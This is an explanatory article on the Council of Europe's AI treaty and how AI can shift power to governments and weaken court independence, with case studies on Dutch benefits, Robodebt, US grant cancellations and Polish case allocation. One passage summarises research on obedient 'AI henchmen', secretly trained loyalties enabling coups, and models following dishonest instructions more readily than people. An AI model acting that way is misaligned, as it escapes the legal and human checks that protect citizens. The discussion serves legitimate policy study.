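# AI risks to the separation of powers and judicial independence

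## What does the Council of Europe's AI treaty say about the separation of powers and the courts?

Governments and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort claims, draft documents and predict behaviour. Some of these uses can upset the balance between the branches of the state. A ministry may gain powers that parliament cannot monitor, or a judge may lose some freedom to decide a case on its merits. The Council of Europe's AI treaty explicitly addresses both dangers.

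The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 European states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU) and has more members, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe (2026) called it the first legally binding treaty of its kind when the European Parliament approved it in March 2026. It is not yet in force.

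Article 5 of the treaty rests on four constitutional ideas. The separation of powers divides state power among a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out and courts that judge disputes under it. Checks and balances let each branch limit the others. For example, a parliament can hold an inquiry into a ministry, and a court can strike down an unlawful decision (judicial review). Judicial independence is the freedom of judges and courts to decide cases on law and evidence, without pressure from the government, the litigants or anyone else. Under the rule of law, public laws bind everyone, including the state, and independent courts apply them equally. A country can have some of these without the others, but formally separate branches are of little use if, for instance, parliament never questions a minister.

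### Article 5(1), phrase by phrase

Article 5(1) of the Framework Convention requires each Party (a state or organisation bound by the treaty) to "adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure" that AI systems "are not used to undermine" the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of its democratic institutions and processes. These expressly include the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice (people's practical ability to bring a case before a court). All three quoted phrases are less strict than they seem.

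"Adopt or maintain" means that a Party can pass new law or rely on law it already has. In the Explanatory Report, the treaty's official commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) calls the two routes potentially "equally sufficient". Besides statutes, the measures can include circulars, interpretative guidance, internal procedures and case law. A state whose constitution already guarantees independent courts could therefore argue that it has complied. The phrase does not specify when existing law is no longer enough. For example, a rule against ministers telephoning judges does not prevent a justice ministry from choosing and configuring the software that judges use to draft their rulings.

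The phrase "seek to ensure" in Article 5(1) creates a duty to try. Article 4, on human rights, instead requires Parties to take measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations, which the drafters describe as an obligation of result. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis from Lund University, finds "seek to ensure" weaker than "ensure" in Article 15(2), which concerns telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The same reasoning applies to Article 5(1), so a state is not in breach merely because its parliament loses control of an automated agency. A critic would have to show that the state had no measures in place or that its measures did not seriously aim to prevent the loss, and nobody has specified how serious the attempt must be.

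The two articles probably differ less in practice than in wording. Stoyanova doubts that Article 4 can require states to achieve a result, because human rights courts consider whether a state knew or should have known of the risk and whether it took reasonable steps, rather than holding it responsible for every harm.

"Not used to undermine" is the most ambiguous of the three, since it could refer to purpose or effect. Both the English and the French, "utilisés pour porter atteinte", lean towards purpose. On that reading, the article would cover a government that deploys AI to intimidate judges, but little else. Few officials install a fraud-scoring system to weaken parliament or the courts; the benefits scandals grew out of attempts to save money and catch cheats. Reading the phrase by effect fits the rest of the treaty better. The treaty's stated aim is that AI activities be "fully consistent"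 with democracy and the rule of law, and the commentary on Article 5 refers throughout to risks, which can exist without anyone intending harm. Still, a government that wanted the narrow reading could cite the article's wording in support.

### What changed during the drafting

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a body of state delegates, negotiated the treaty and released four drafts between June 2022 and December 2023. The drafts show what changed but rarely who wanted the changes, and the states' positions remain secret. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they "are not publicly accessible". Critics have blamed the United States, which took part as an observer, for diluting the safeguards and shutting out civil society.

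Article 5(1) hardly changed between the December 2023 draft and the final text. The draft marks disputed wording with square brackets (Council of Europe, 2023), but Article 5(1) has none. It already includes "seek to ensure" and differs from the final version only by a "the" and a comma. The losses that matter for the separation of powers were in the surrounding provisions.

The first draft, in 2022, required AI in the public sector to have "an appropriate legal basis", and required officials to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. According to Stoyanova, the negotiators narrowed these requirements in January 2023 to systems "substantially informing" official decisions, and removed them altogether in July. This may be the most important deletion, because a ministry that needs a legal basis for a new system must often get it from parliament, which can then ask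 questions before the system is running.

Successive drafts of the treaty weakened its provisions on supervision. The 2022 draft provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on an AI system. The drafters removed the possibility of a ban in January 2023, the word "authorities" in July and the reference to supervision in December, leaving "oversight mechanisms". The December draft also contained a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers, which the final treaty lacks. The omission is a loss for parliamentary inquiries, which often depend on someone inside a ministry being willing to talk. In Article 5(2), on public debate, the drafters replaced a bracketed reference to decisions free from undue influence or manipulation with a reference to people's ability to "freely form opinions".

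One provision, on accountability, became stronger during the negotiations. In December 2023 the negotiators had not decided whether Parties must "ensure" accountability or only seek to, nor whether accountability should extend beyond violations of human rights. They chose the more demanding option on both questions. Article 9 of the final text requires measures to "ensure" that someone answers for the harm when AI damages democracy or the rule of law, as well as when it damages human rights, which makes the treaty firmer about accountability for harm than about preventing it.

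### The official commentary on Article 5

Paragraphs 42 to 48 of the Explanatory Report deal with Article 5. They are not binding, and the report's opening lines say it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova still considers it a legitimate aid to interpretation, because the general law of treaties lets lawyers consult such material when a text is unclear.

The drafters first say that AI might help citizens understand politics and bring representatives closer to the people they represent. They then list threats, mostly to elections and public debate: disinformation, manipulated content and unlawful surveillance. They give courts a single clause, noting that people could use AI tools to "influence court rulings". The drafters concede that there is no agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes", and rely instead on the basic features that all democratic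 countries share.

Paragraph 46 lists what this might include:

- the separation of powers among the executive, legislative and judicial branches;
- checks and balances between the branches, "including effective oversight of the executive branch";
- where a country has one, a balanced distribution of powers between levels of government, which brings in regional and local authorities;
- political pluralism and fair access to public debate;
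- participation through free and fair elections and in other ways;
- majority rule that respects the rights of political minorities;
- the rule of law, which the drafters explain as legality, legal certainty and non-arbitrariness, together with access to justice and its proper administration;
- judicial independence.

The list goes further than the treaty by including checks and balances and oversight of the executive. Article 5(1) mentions neither, though they are what a government's use of AI is most likely to erode. But the sentence introducing the list says only that Parties "may wish to focus, for example," on these risks, so ignoring every item would not in itself breach the treaty. The drafters also give no examples of how a system might weaken a parliamentary committee or a regional government, which leaves officials with little help in identifying which systems to worry about.

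Paragraph 45, the nearest thing to an instruction, calls for careful consideration of the risks to democracy and the rule of law before any use of AI in these settings, and for rules and safeguards to accompany that use. Article 16 makes risk assessment a general duty, and the Council of Europe has published a voluntary method for it, HUDERIA.

Outside commentary offers limited help. A 2020 study for the Council of Europe found that human rights law protects identifiable individuals but deals poorly with harm to institutions. Stoyanova cites Article 5 as the treaty's answer to this gap, but only in a footnote, and concentrates on the provisions about individual rights.

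### Which systems, and whose

Article 2 of the Framework Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report contrasts such systems with simpler, traditional software that only executes rules written by people. This distinction makes sense for a treaty about AI but is poorly suited to protecting the separation of powers. A formula that officials wrote out in full and that sends thousands of unlawful debt notices may sideline parliament and the courts as thoroughly as a learning system would, yet the treaty does not cover it.

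The treaty covers public authorities of every kind and at every level, including courts, ministries and town councils. It also covers private firms that act on an authority's behalf, and the drafters had contractors and public procurement in mind. A government therefore keeps its obligations when it buys a system instead of building one.

Early drafts of the treaty applied to public and private actors alike, but the negotiators dropped this in July 2023. Under Article 3(1)(b), a state must still "address" the risks that other private firms create, but it can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those firms or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply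 the treaty's obligations to private firms. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI products and their use. Ukraine has chosen other measures. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, since both let the state decide what firms must do.

The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A Party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests".

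### Old law and secret work

The worry that a government could join the treaty, change nothing and still call itself compliant dates back to the drafts. In July 2023, the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published a civil society statement arguing that the treaty should respect the rights in other conventions and not recast them as "mere principles". That month's draft dropped several concrete rights for people subject to AI, including the right to human review.

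According to the treaty's drafters, a state can rely on existing law to meet its obligations only after it has assessed whether that law is adequate. Paragraph 18 of the Explanatory Report calls it "crucial" that each Party first assess the risks and then consider which measures would address them. Stoyanova adds that general wording need not mean weak obligations. The EU AI Act is more detailed and lists high-risk uses, but a listed system can fall outside the category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or preparatory work. The treaty has no such exceptions, and human rights courts may draw on its principles in developing their own case law.

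The AI treaty's remedies protect judicial independence better than they protect parliamentary oversight. Article 14 requires remedies for violations of human rights, but not for a breach of Article 5 as such. An independent tribunal is a human right under the European Convention on Human Rights, so a litigant whose judge was not independent has a claim to bring. A parliament that has lost track of what an automated ministry is doing has no comparable claim.

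The security exemption is harder to defend, because executive power is strongest and scrutiny weakest in intelligence and security work. Exempt activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions and processes. Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report adds that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when the state uses them for other purposes.

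Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft limited the exemption to "essential" security interests and allowed it only "if" the activity was lawful. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with the softer "with the understanding that". But it keeps the mention of respect for democratic institutions, which appeared in only one of the four options.

The conditions have no one to enforce them. The treaty does not say who decides whether a system serves national security, and paragraph 32 ties respect for democratic institutions to what each Party's own legislation provides, read in line with international law. A government that labels a surveillance system a security matter need not apply the rest of the treaty to it, including the rules on reporting and oversight. The government must still obey the law that already bound it, but that law offers little protection unless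 courts and parliamentary committees can examine secret work.

### Supervision and current status

Each Party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private firms. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a body of state representatives set up under Article 23 of the Framework Convention. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, help settle disputes amicably and hold public hearings. The article gives it no power to punish a state or hear a citizen's complaint. Stoyanova observes that Article 23 does not describe it as an oversight body, although making recommendations arguably involves some oversight.

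Article 26 imposes a firmer duty at the domestic level. Each Party must set up or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, and must "ensure", rather than "seek to ensure", that it works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The Explanatory Report, as Stoyanova quotes it, calls for "a sufficient degree of distance" from the executive and the legislature. This is a real safeguard against executive power, perhaps the best in the treaty. Stoyanova argues that it is weakened because the drafters did not ask for distance from private companies or connect the oversight bodies to the articles on remedies.

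None of these arrangements is operating yet. On 23 October 2026 the official Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is not a member state. Signatories that have not ratified include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, which are member states, and the United States, Canada and Japan, which are not. A state or the EU must submit its first report within two years of becoming a Party, and there are no Parties yet.

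## How can AI shift power to the executive?

Software can upset the balance between a government, its parliament and its courts in three ways. An agency can build its own reading of a statute into a system that then governs people's lives without any vote. An agency can also make so many decisions, with so little explanation, that courts and parliaments lose track of them. Finally, it could use AI to do the work of officials who might have refused an unlawful order. Only the first two have happened so far, and in the best-known cases the software did less of the damage than people tend to assume.

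### Code that works as law

Suppose a statute grants a benefit to anyone who is "actively seeking work". An official reviewing a claim can decide that four serious applications are enough. A program that decides claims automatically needs a number, so the agency's programmers, rather than the legislature, settle on ten applications a month, logged on its website, and a person with nine loses the money. To set a binding threshold openly, the ministry would normally have to issue a regulation, which it must publish and which parliament in many countries can reject. If the programmers enter the same threshold in a configuration file, it applies to every claimant on the day the system goes live, without going through that process.

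A machine-learning model makes the policy harder to spot because nobody writes the whole rule down. The agency picks the past cases the model learns from, defines what counts as a bad outcome, and sets the score above which a claim gets a closer look. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also leads to checks on more honest people. Parliaments debate this kind of trade-off, but they may not get the chance when the agency sets the cut-off itself.

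*Algorithmic Rule By Law*, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2024), argues that handing important administrative decisions to algorithms can erode the rule of law. The title contrasts the rule of law with rule by law, in which a government uses law to control everyone else. *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2026) observes that governments now use algorithms to interpret, implement and enforce regulation in areas from welfare to asylum. Interpretation is especially sensitive because courts are supposed to have the final say on what the law means.

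In the chapter *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2024) tests the practice against six principles of EU law, which the EU lists as legality, legal certainty, a ban on arbitrary executive power, effective judicial protection, equality before the law and the separation of powers. The ten-applications rule violates several of these because parliament did not make it, claimants cannot look it up, and a judge may never learn that it exists.

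A review of *From law to code* (2026), a book by the Brussels think tank FEPS, opens with a social affairs minister promising on the evening news to end paperwork and long waits. This is a fair picture of how governments introduce AI systems.

Officials have always filled gaps in statutes, and ministries ran on circulars and internal guidance long before computers, so the problem is partly an old one. But a caseworker can depart from a circular when the facts are unusual, and a claimant's lawyer can usually obtain it and argue that it is wrong. Neither is possible with code unless someone publishes the rules and builds in a way to override them. Parliament can require both if it knows that code is being used to fill gaps in the statute.

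### Too many decisions to review

Courts supervise agencies one case at a time, which works badly when an agency makes millions of decisions. A hypothetical agency that makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20,000 errors. If 1% of the people wronged sue, courts receive 200 cases. The agency's lawyers see that they would lose and settle all 200, but they fight and win the cases brought over correct decisions. At the end of the year, no court has ruled against the agency, and 19,800 errors remain.

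The arrangement also costs the agency little. If the average error costs a claimant €2,000, the agency pays €400,000 in settlements and keeps €39.6 million that it should not have.

A small agency staffed entirely by people could also avoid adverse rulings by settling the strong cases against it. Each settlement is lawful, and the claimant is usually glad to have it. With 20,000 decisions a year and the same error rates, such an agency would make 400 mistakes and face four good cases. Automation increases the scale, and it also produces errors that often share a cause. Caseworkers go wrong in different ways, so a ruling against one of them settles little about the others. If a single line of code produced all 20,000 of an automated system's errors, a single judgment could undo them all. Automated mistakes are therefore easier to correct once a court rules, but the agency also has a much stronger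 reason to settle before that happens.

Fewer people sue when decisions come without reasons, because someone who receives an unexplained demand for money may not realise that it is wrong. If only one wronged person in a thousand sues, the 200 cases become 20. Members of parliament depend on letters from constituents and on information from ministers, who can pass on only what their departments know. If a model produces a score without an explanation, the department may know little about how the model reached it.

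The calculation assumes that agencies can recognise a losing case and that nobody brings a class action, but neither is always true. The real cases are also more complicated, and in the most famous one the judges had many chances to object.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, and the tax administration checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official manually checked the highest-scoring applications but got no information about why the score was high. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory.

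The model selected people for inspection, but their financial ruin resulted from what officials did next. If a parent could not document part of the childcare costs, or had failed to pay a small share of them, the tax administration often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them ordinary payment plans. This all-or-nothing policy rested on a strict interpretation of the benefits legislation, and that interpretation predated the model. Officials also found many of the victims without the model, by investigating childminding agencies and then stopping the allowances of the parents who used them.

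An early, often-repeated estimate put the number of parents harmed at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more. Thousands of families suffered severe financial trouble and damage to their relationships and health, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2021). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The following month, the speaker of the Dutch lower house wrote to ask the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which laws and practices had caused "power and countervailing power" to work insufficiently, according to the request reproduced in the commission's opinion (Venice Commission, 2021). Before the opinion was published, DutchNews' *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021) reported from a leaked copy that the country would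 need to overhaul its legislation, its implementation of the law and its case law, which together involve all three branches of government.

The Commission found serious and systemic failings in all three branches of government. Information did not flow properly within the executive, and Parliament scrutinised too little. The highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the strict approach for years and only began to apply proportionality (the principle that a penalty should fit the fault) to the repayments in 2019. Dutch judges may not strike down an Act of Parliament for breaching the constitution, and the Commission raised constitutional review as a possible remedy.

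The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) was mild overall. It described the Netherlands as a well-functioning state and said that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work". *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), a second article on Verfassungsblog, called the opinion evasive. The criticism is fair, because parents lost in court and went on paying for years before those mechanisms worked.

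The AI model does more to explain who was harmed than how severe the harm was. The tax administration would still have reclaimed full years of allowance over small mistakes without it, though probably from a different mix of people. If there had been no all-or-nothing policy, the model would still have discriminated, but the parents it singled out would mostly have faced a check and a modest bill. The model does illustrate code working as law, since no legislature voted to treat foreign nationality as a warning sign of a false claim. The case is a weaker example of the volume problem, because parents did reach the courts, which sided with the government.

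### Robodebt: losing in private

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was set up to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Members of a tribunal saw what was wrong with it, but for years this made little difference. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the system took their annual income from tax records and, if they did not supply better evidence, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights.

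A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits in the second half while earning nothing. Averaging that income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The system then raises a debt, which the student has to disprove. In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement said at least A$1.76 billion had been unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people.

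In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. The government went ahead without it, and so avoided a parliamentary debate in which someone might have worked through an example like the student's.

The Commission also examined appeals against the debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts that rested on averaging, and one of them, the law professor Terry Carney, held in 2017 that the method had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. The department accepted them for the individuals concerned, but it did not appeal to the level where decisions were public, and it kept raising debts the same way. It had no adequate system for identifying decisions that mattered beyond the individual case. The Commission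 recommended creating one and publishing significant first-level decisions.

This closely resembles the case of the invented agency, except that the department avoided a precedent by losing quietly instead of settling. The tribunal members were already right, so somebody needed to apply their reasoning in one file to the other 433,000. Better judges would not have solved that problem.

The treaty would probably not have covered Robodebt's invented debts either, because officials had fixed the calculation in advance (divide annual earnings by 26), though an advocate could argue that the system "inferred" fortnightly earnings from annual ones. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report does name the distribution of welfare benefits as a use of AI that could harm people across a whole society. The Dutch risk model, which selected people for checks, would fall within the treaty's definition of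 AI because it learned from past cases.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than $100 million in grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds scholarship and cultural projects. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting team, carried out much of the work. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and their evidence shows an executive using AI in an unusually direct way.

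According to the plaintiffs' filings, as summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE used ChatGPT to find grants connected with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The prompts flagged projects that mentioned particular races, ethnicities and genders. Spreadsheets recorded the chatbot's classifications and its "DEI rationales". Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities, told them "it's your decision", and they rejected recommendations he made. Fox drafted the termination notices and sent them from an unofficial email address.

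On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided the case for the plaintiffs without a trial (*Opinion And Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion For Summary Judgment*, 2026). PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reported that she found the cancellations unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding.

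The second finding matters most for the separation of powers. Congress had funded the NEH and entrusted the grants to its chair, but people with no legal power over the money made the decisions. Officials chose the political test and the acting chair gave way, so ChatGPT did not cause this. The plaintiffs' evidence also included lists of search terms, so the team could have done a cruder version of the job with a keyword search. The chatbot let two outsiders get through the grants quickly and supplied something resembling a reason for each. It also turned a plain-English prompt into a rule for spending public money, which is another case of the configuration-file problem.

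The court was an effective check here, although it took 13 months to reach a final judgment. The grant recipients were well placed to sue because they knew what they had lost and national associations with good lawyers took up the case, while a benefit claimant with a €2,000 debt has neither advantage.

### Officials who cannot refuse

Governments act through people, who sometimes resist orders. A tax inspector asked to audit the president's opponents can refuse, stall, resign or call a journalist. This possibility restrains leaders even when nobody resists, because an order that takes 500 people to carry out is hard to keep secret.

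*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes how automation could remove the restraint that human staff place on a leader. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that do whatever their principal wants and treat the law as an obstacle. Neither the threat of prison nor a guilty conscience would deter them. If such agents replace enough staff, a leader needs fewer willing accomplices and leaves fewer witnesses. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, extends the argument to coups. It identifies three risks: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly trained into AI systems, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, but a leader with a sufficiently capable and obedient AI workforce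 might not need either.

No documented case shows a government doing this. The humanities grants come closest, since a chatbot and two outsiders made judgments that belonged to the agency, but a human with the power to refuse was still involved. The premise has some experimental support. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025) found that when people and language models received the same instructions to cheat for someone else's gain, the models carried out the blatantly dishonest ones far more often. However, the stakes were small, and developers have since replaced those models.

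The forecast may also overestimate how much human officials restrain the executive. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told managers that Robodebt was wrong, but the scheme continued. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing policy for years. Staff like Taylor did give testimony that helped the Royal Commission reconstruct events, and an inquiry into an automated office might have no such witnesses.

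O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. This would restore some of the lost resistance to illegal orders, but someone must decide what the law requires when it is unclear. Letting the developer decide would give a private company a veto over an elected government, while letting the government decide would make the safeguard depend on the people it is meant to restrain. Agents that refused only flagrantly illegal orders would avoid much of this difficulty, but they would not have stopped Robodebt, whose illegality senior officials overlooked for four years.

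### Using AI to watch the government

AI could also strengthen the other branches. An automated system can store its inputs, settings and scores, which leaves more evidence of bias than a caseworker's prejudice does. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, given the right rules on record-keeping.

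In the humanities litigation, ChatGPT's classifications survived in spreadsheets, and the plaintiffs built part of their case on them. The human deliberations were less well preserved. McDonald testified to having set Signal messages to delete automatically after a few days. The government also resisted handing over its records until McMahon had ordered it to comply more than once.

Records also help with the volume problem because they let an auditor check a random sample. An auditor who draws 1,000 of the invented agency's million decisions should find about 20 errors. The margin of error is roughly nine either way, which puts the true error rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. The auditor can then tell parliament that thousands of people are losing money, and the agency cannot avoid that finding by settling individual cases. AI could make such checks cheaper or extend them to every file.

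Some public bodies already do something similar. Brazil's federal audit court uses a tool called Alice to scan government tender notices and alert auditors to possible irregularities. Staff in the US House of Representatives use language-processing software to see how a bill would change existing law. Both tools are useful, but neither examines how an agency treats individual citizens.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used across the Dutch government and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. The auditors used largely conventional methods, and they needed a legal right to inspect the systems more than they needed AI. Parliamentary committees and claimants' lawyers seldom have that right.

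## How can AI compromise independent courts?

Courts use some of the same software as the agencies they supervise, and that software can undermine judges' independence even if nobody gives them an order. Pressure can come from outside, through whoever controls the tools, such as a justice ministry that runs the program assigning cases or a company whose product drafts rulings. It can also come from within, when judges get used to following a tool even though nobody wants a particular result. The Explanatory Report remarks that people could use AI to influence court rulings, which better describes outside pressure.

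European case law already protects judges from a fairly broad range of outside pressure. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice decided a dispute over bans on two Italian football officials. According to Verwaltungsrichter:innen-Vereinigung's *EuGH* (2026), a summary by an association of Austrian administrative judges, the court held that the law must protect judges from indirect influence as well as from instructions, including influence from non-state bodies such as sports federations. The case did not involve AI, but the same principle could apply to software vendors, which are also outside bodies.

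The same case law also requires impartiality, which means keeping an equal distance from both parties and having no stake in the result. A judge who copies a risk score into a bail decision may meet both conditions, so the usual tests could fail to detect deference to a machine.

### Choosing the judge by computer

Suppose a court has ten judges, three of whom usually side with the government. If cases are assigned at random, the government gets a friendly judge 30% of the time. If an official can take the case away from an unfriendly judge and order a new draw among the other nine, the chance rises to 53%, and a second redraw raises it to 71%. This works even if every draw is random and no minister contacts a judge.

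Poland has assigned cases to judges by computer since January 2018. Its justice ministry developed the System of Random Case Allocation (SLPS in Polish), and the minister sets its rules by regulation. Stopping court officials from steering cases to chosen judges was a sensible aim, but the system left the executive in control of how cases are assigned.

SLPS is probably not AI under the treaty's definition, because it picks judges with a random number generator, which infers nothing from its input. CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* calls it "AI-driven", while EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary on the litigation, doubts the label. The arguments in the case about who controls the program would still apply equally to a learning system, which would be harder to check.

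Outsiders struggled to check even this system. Polish media reported that SLPS had assigned several politically sensitive trials of one person to the same judge. That alone proves little, because in a court of ten judges, three trials will all go to the same judge one time in a hundred by chance. To tell chance from manipulation, someone has to inspect the program and its records. The Moje Państwo Foundation, a transparency group, fought the ministry for four years to obtain the algorithm (*Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!*, 2021). The Supreme Administrative Court accepted that the algorithm could be public information, but DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* finds that the judgment left the limits of the public's right to see it unclear.

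Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* criticises a court that refused, partly on security grounds, to release the algorithm's source code. The government does publish a 44-page description of how the draw should work, gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analytyczna* (2025), which covers the version in use since 24 June 2025. But readers have to trust the ministry that the program on its servers matches this description.

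In 2025 a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge drawn at random by the SLPS system could be an independent tribunal. The Warsaw court's administrative board had released the original judge from her cases, and SLPS then drew a replacement. EU Law Radar writes that a random redraw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity".

The Court of Justice ruled largely in Poland's favour on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that a bench drawn by the country's random case allocation system counts as independent and impartial when the original judge asked to give up the cases, even if that judge cannot challenge the reassignment. The court added that the system should run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. In March 2025, it had already ruled on withdrawing cases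 without a judge's consent, after a court board in Słupsk took about 70 cases from a judge who had not agreed. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Independence of judges* (2025) states that such withdrawals require objective and precise criteria and written reasons. The two rulings do more to prevent unfair reassignments than to let anyone verify the software.

Meanwhile, a new justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, had reduced the role of the draw. He announced in October 2025 that SLPS would pick only the reporting judge on a three-judge panel, and that the head of the court's department would select the other two under a set procedure. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) quotes his reason, which was that one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case. Judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", after the former minister Zbigniew Ziobro.

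Opponents said the change was worse than the problem it was meant to fix. Brussels Signal's *Polish government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) reports that the Association of Polish Judges, which it describes as allied with the previous government, says court heads appointed by the minister would now shape the majority on every panel. The association has political reasons for saying so, but it is right about the majority, because two chosen judges can outvote one drawn at random. Żurek's complaint about secret control of the software is also plausible, but letting the minister's appointees choose judges instead of the ministry's software doesn't address it.

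### Ranking judges and drafting their rulings

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a draft judgment with past rulings on similar facts and flags large departures. In a December 2022 opinion on AI in the judiciary, the Supreme People's Court said that AI must never replace the judge and that its output may serve only as a reference. But the opinion allowed courts to consult that output when supervising judges as well as when deciding cases, and it listed warnings about deviating judgments among the functions it wanted courts to develop.

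A judge may think a defendant deserves three years in prison when similar cases average five. The judge can still impose three, but the software may flag the sentence to a superior who has a say in promotions, and the judge will have to explain the difference. After a few such conversations, the judge may start giving sentences closer to the average. The software makes supervision easier and extends it to routine cases that no superior would have had time to read. It did not take away an independence that Chinese judges previously had, since they already worked under close supervision by court leaders and the Communist Party.

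Flagging unusual sentences can help courts detect bribery, since a sentence far below the norm can be a sign of a bribe. It can also make sentencing fairer by making a defendant's punishment depend less on which judge they get. A warning that only the judge sees would serve this second purpose with little risk to judicial independence. Investigating bribery requires telling someone else, but the court could send the flag to an inspector with no influence over the judge's career.

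Article 33 of France's justice reform of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The ban makes it harder for litigants to seek out lenient judges and for campaigns to publish rankings of harsh ones.

The French law also blocks work that the public has good reason to want. If one judge rejected 95% of asylum appeals and a colleague with the same mix of cases rejected 40%, a researcher could not publish a comparison that named them. Judicial independence protects judges from pressure over their decisions, but it does not require banning others from counting those decisions. A narrower law could have kept such profiles out of promotions, discipline and case assignment while still letting journalists and academics publish them. The broader ban makes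 it harder to find out whether the outcome of a case depends on which judge hears it.

Drafting software can influence rulings by making one outcome easier to write than another. If a tool's starting draft dismisses every benefits appeal, a judge who agrees spends ten minutes on corrections, while one who disagrees spends two hours writing new reasons. When a judge has thirty appeals due by Friday, some claimants will lose who would otherwise have won, even though neither the ministry nor the vendor asked for that result. A single update could change the starting text in every court in the country.

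Buying from several vendors may not help courts much. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree far more than language models do on legal questions, even across model families and prompts. Courts could gain more control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines, where the vendor cannot change it without their knowledge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests 20 model set-ups as legal decision-makers, expects users to prefer open-weight models partly for security.

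### What happens when a judge sees the score

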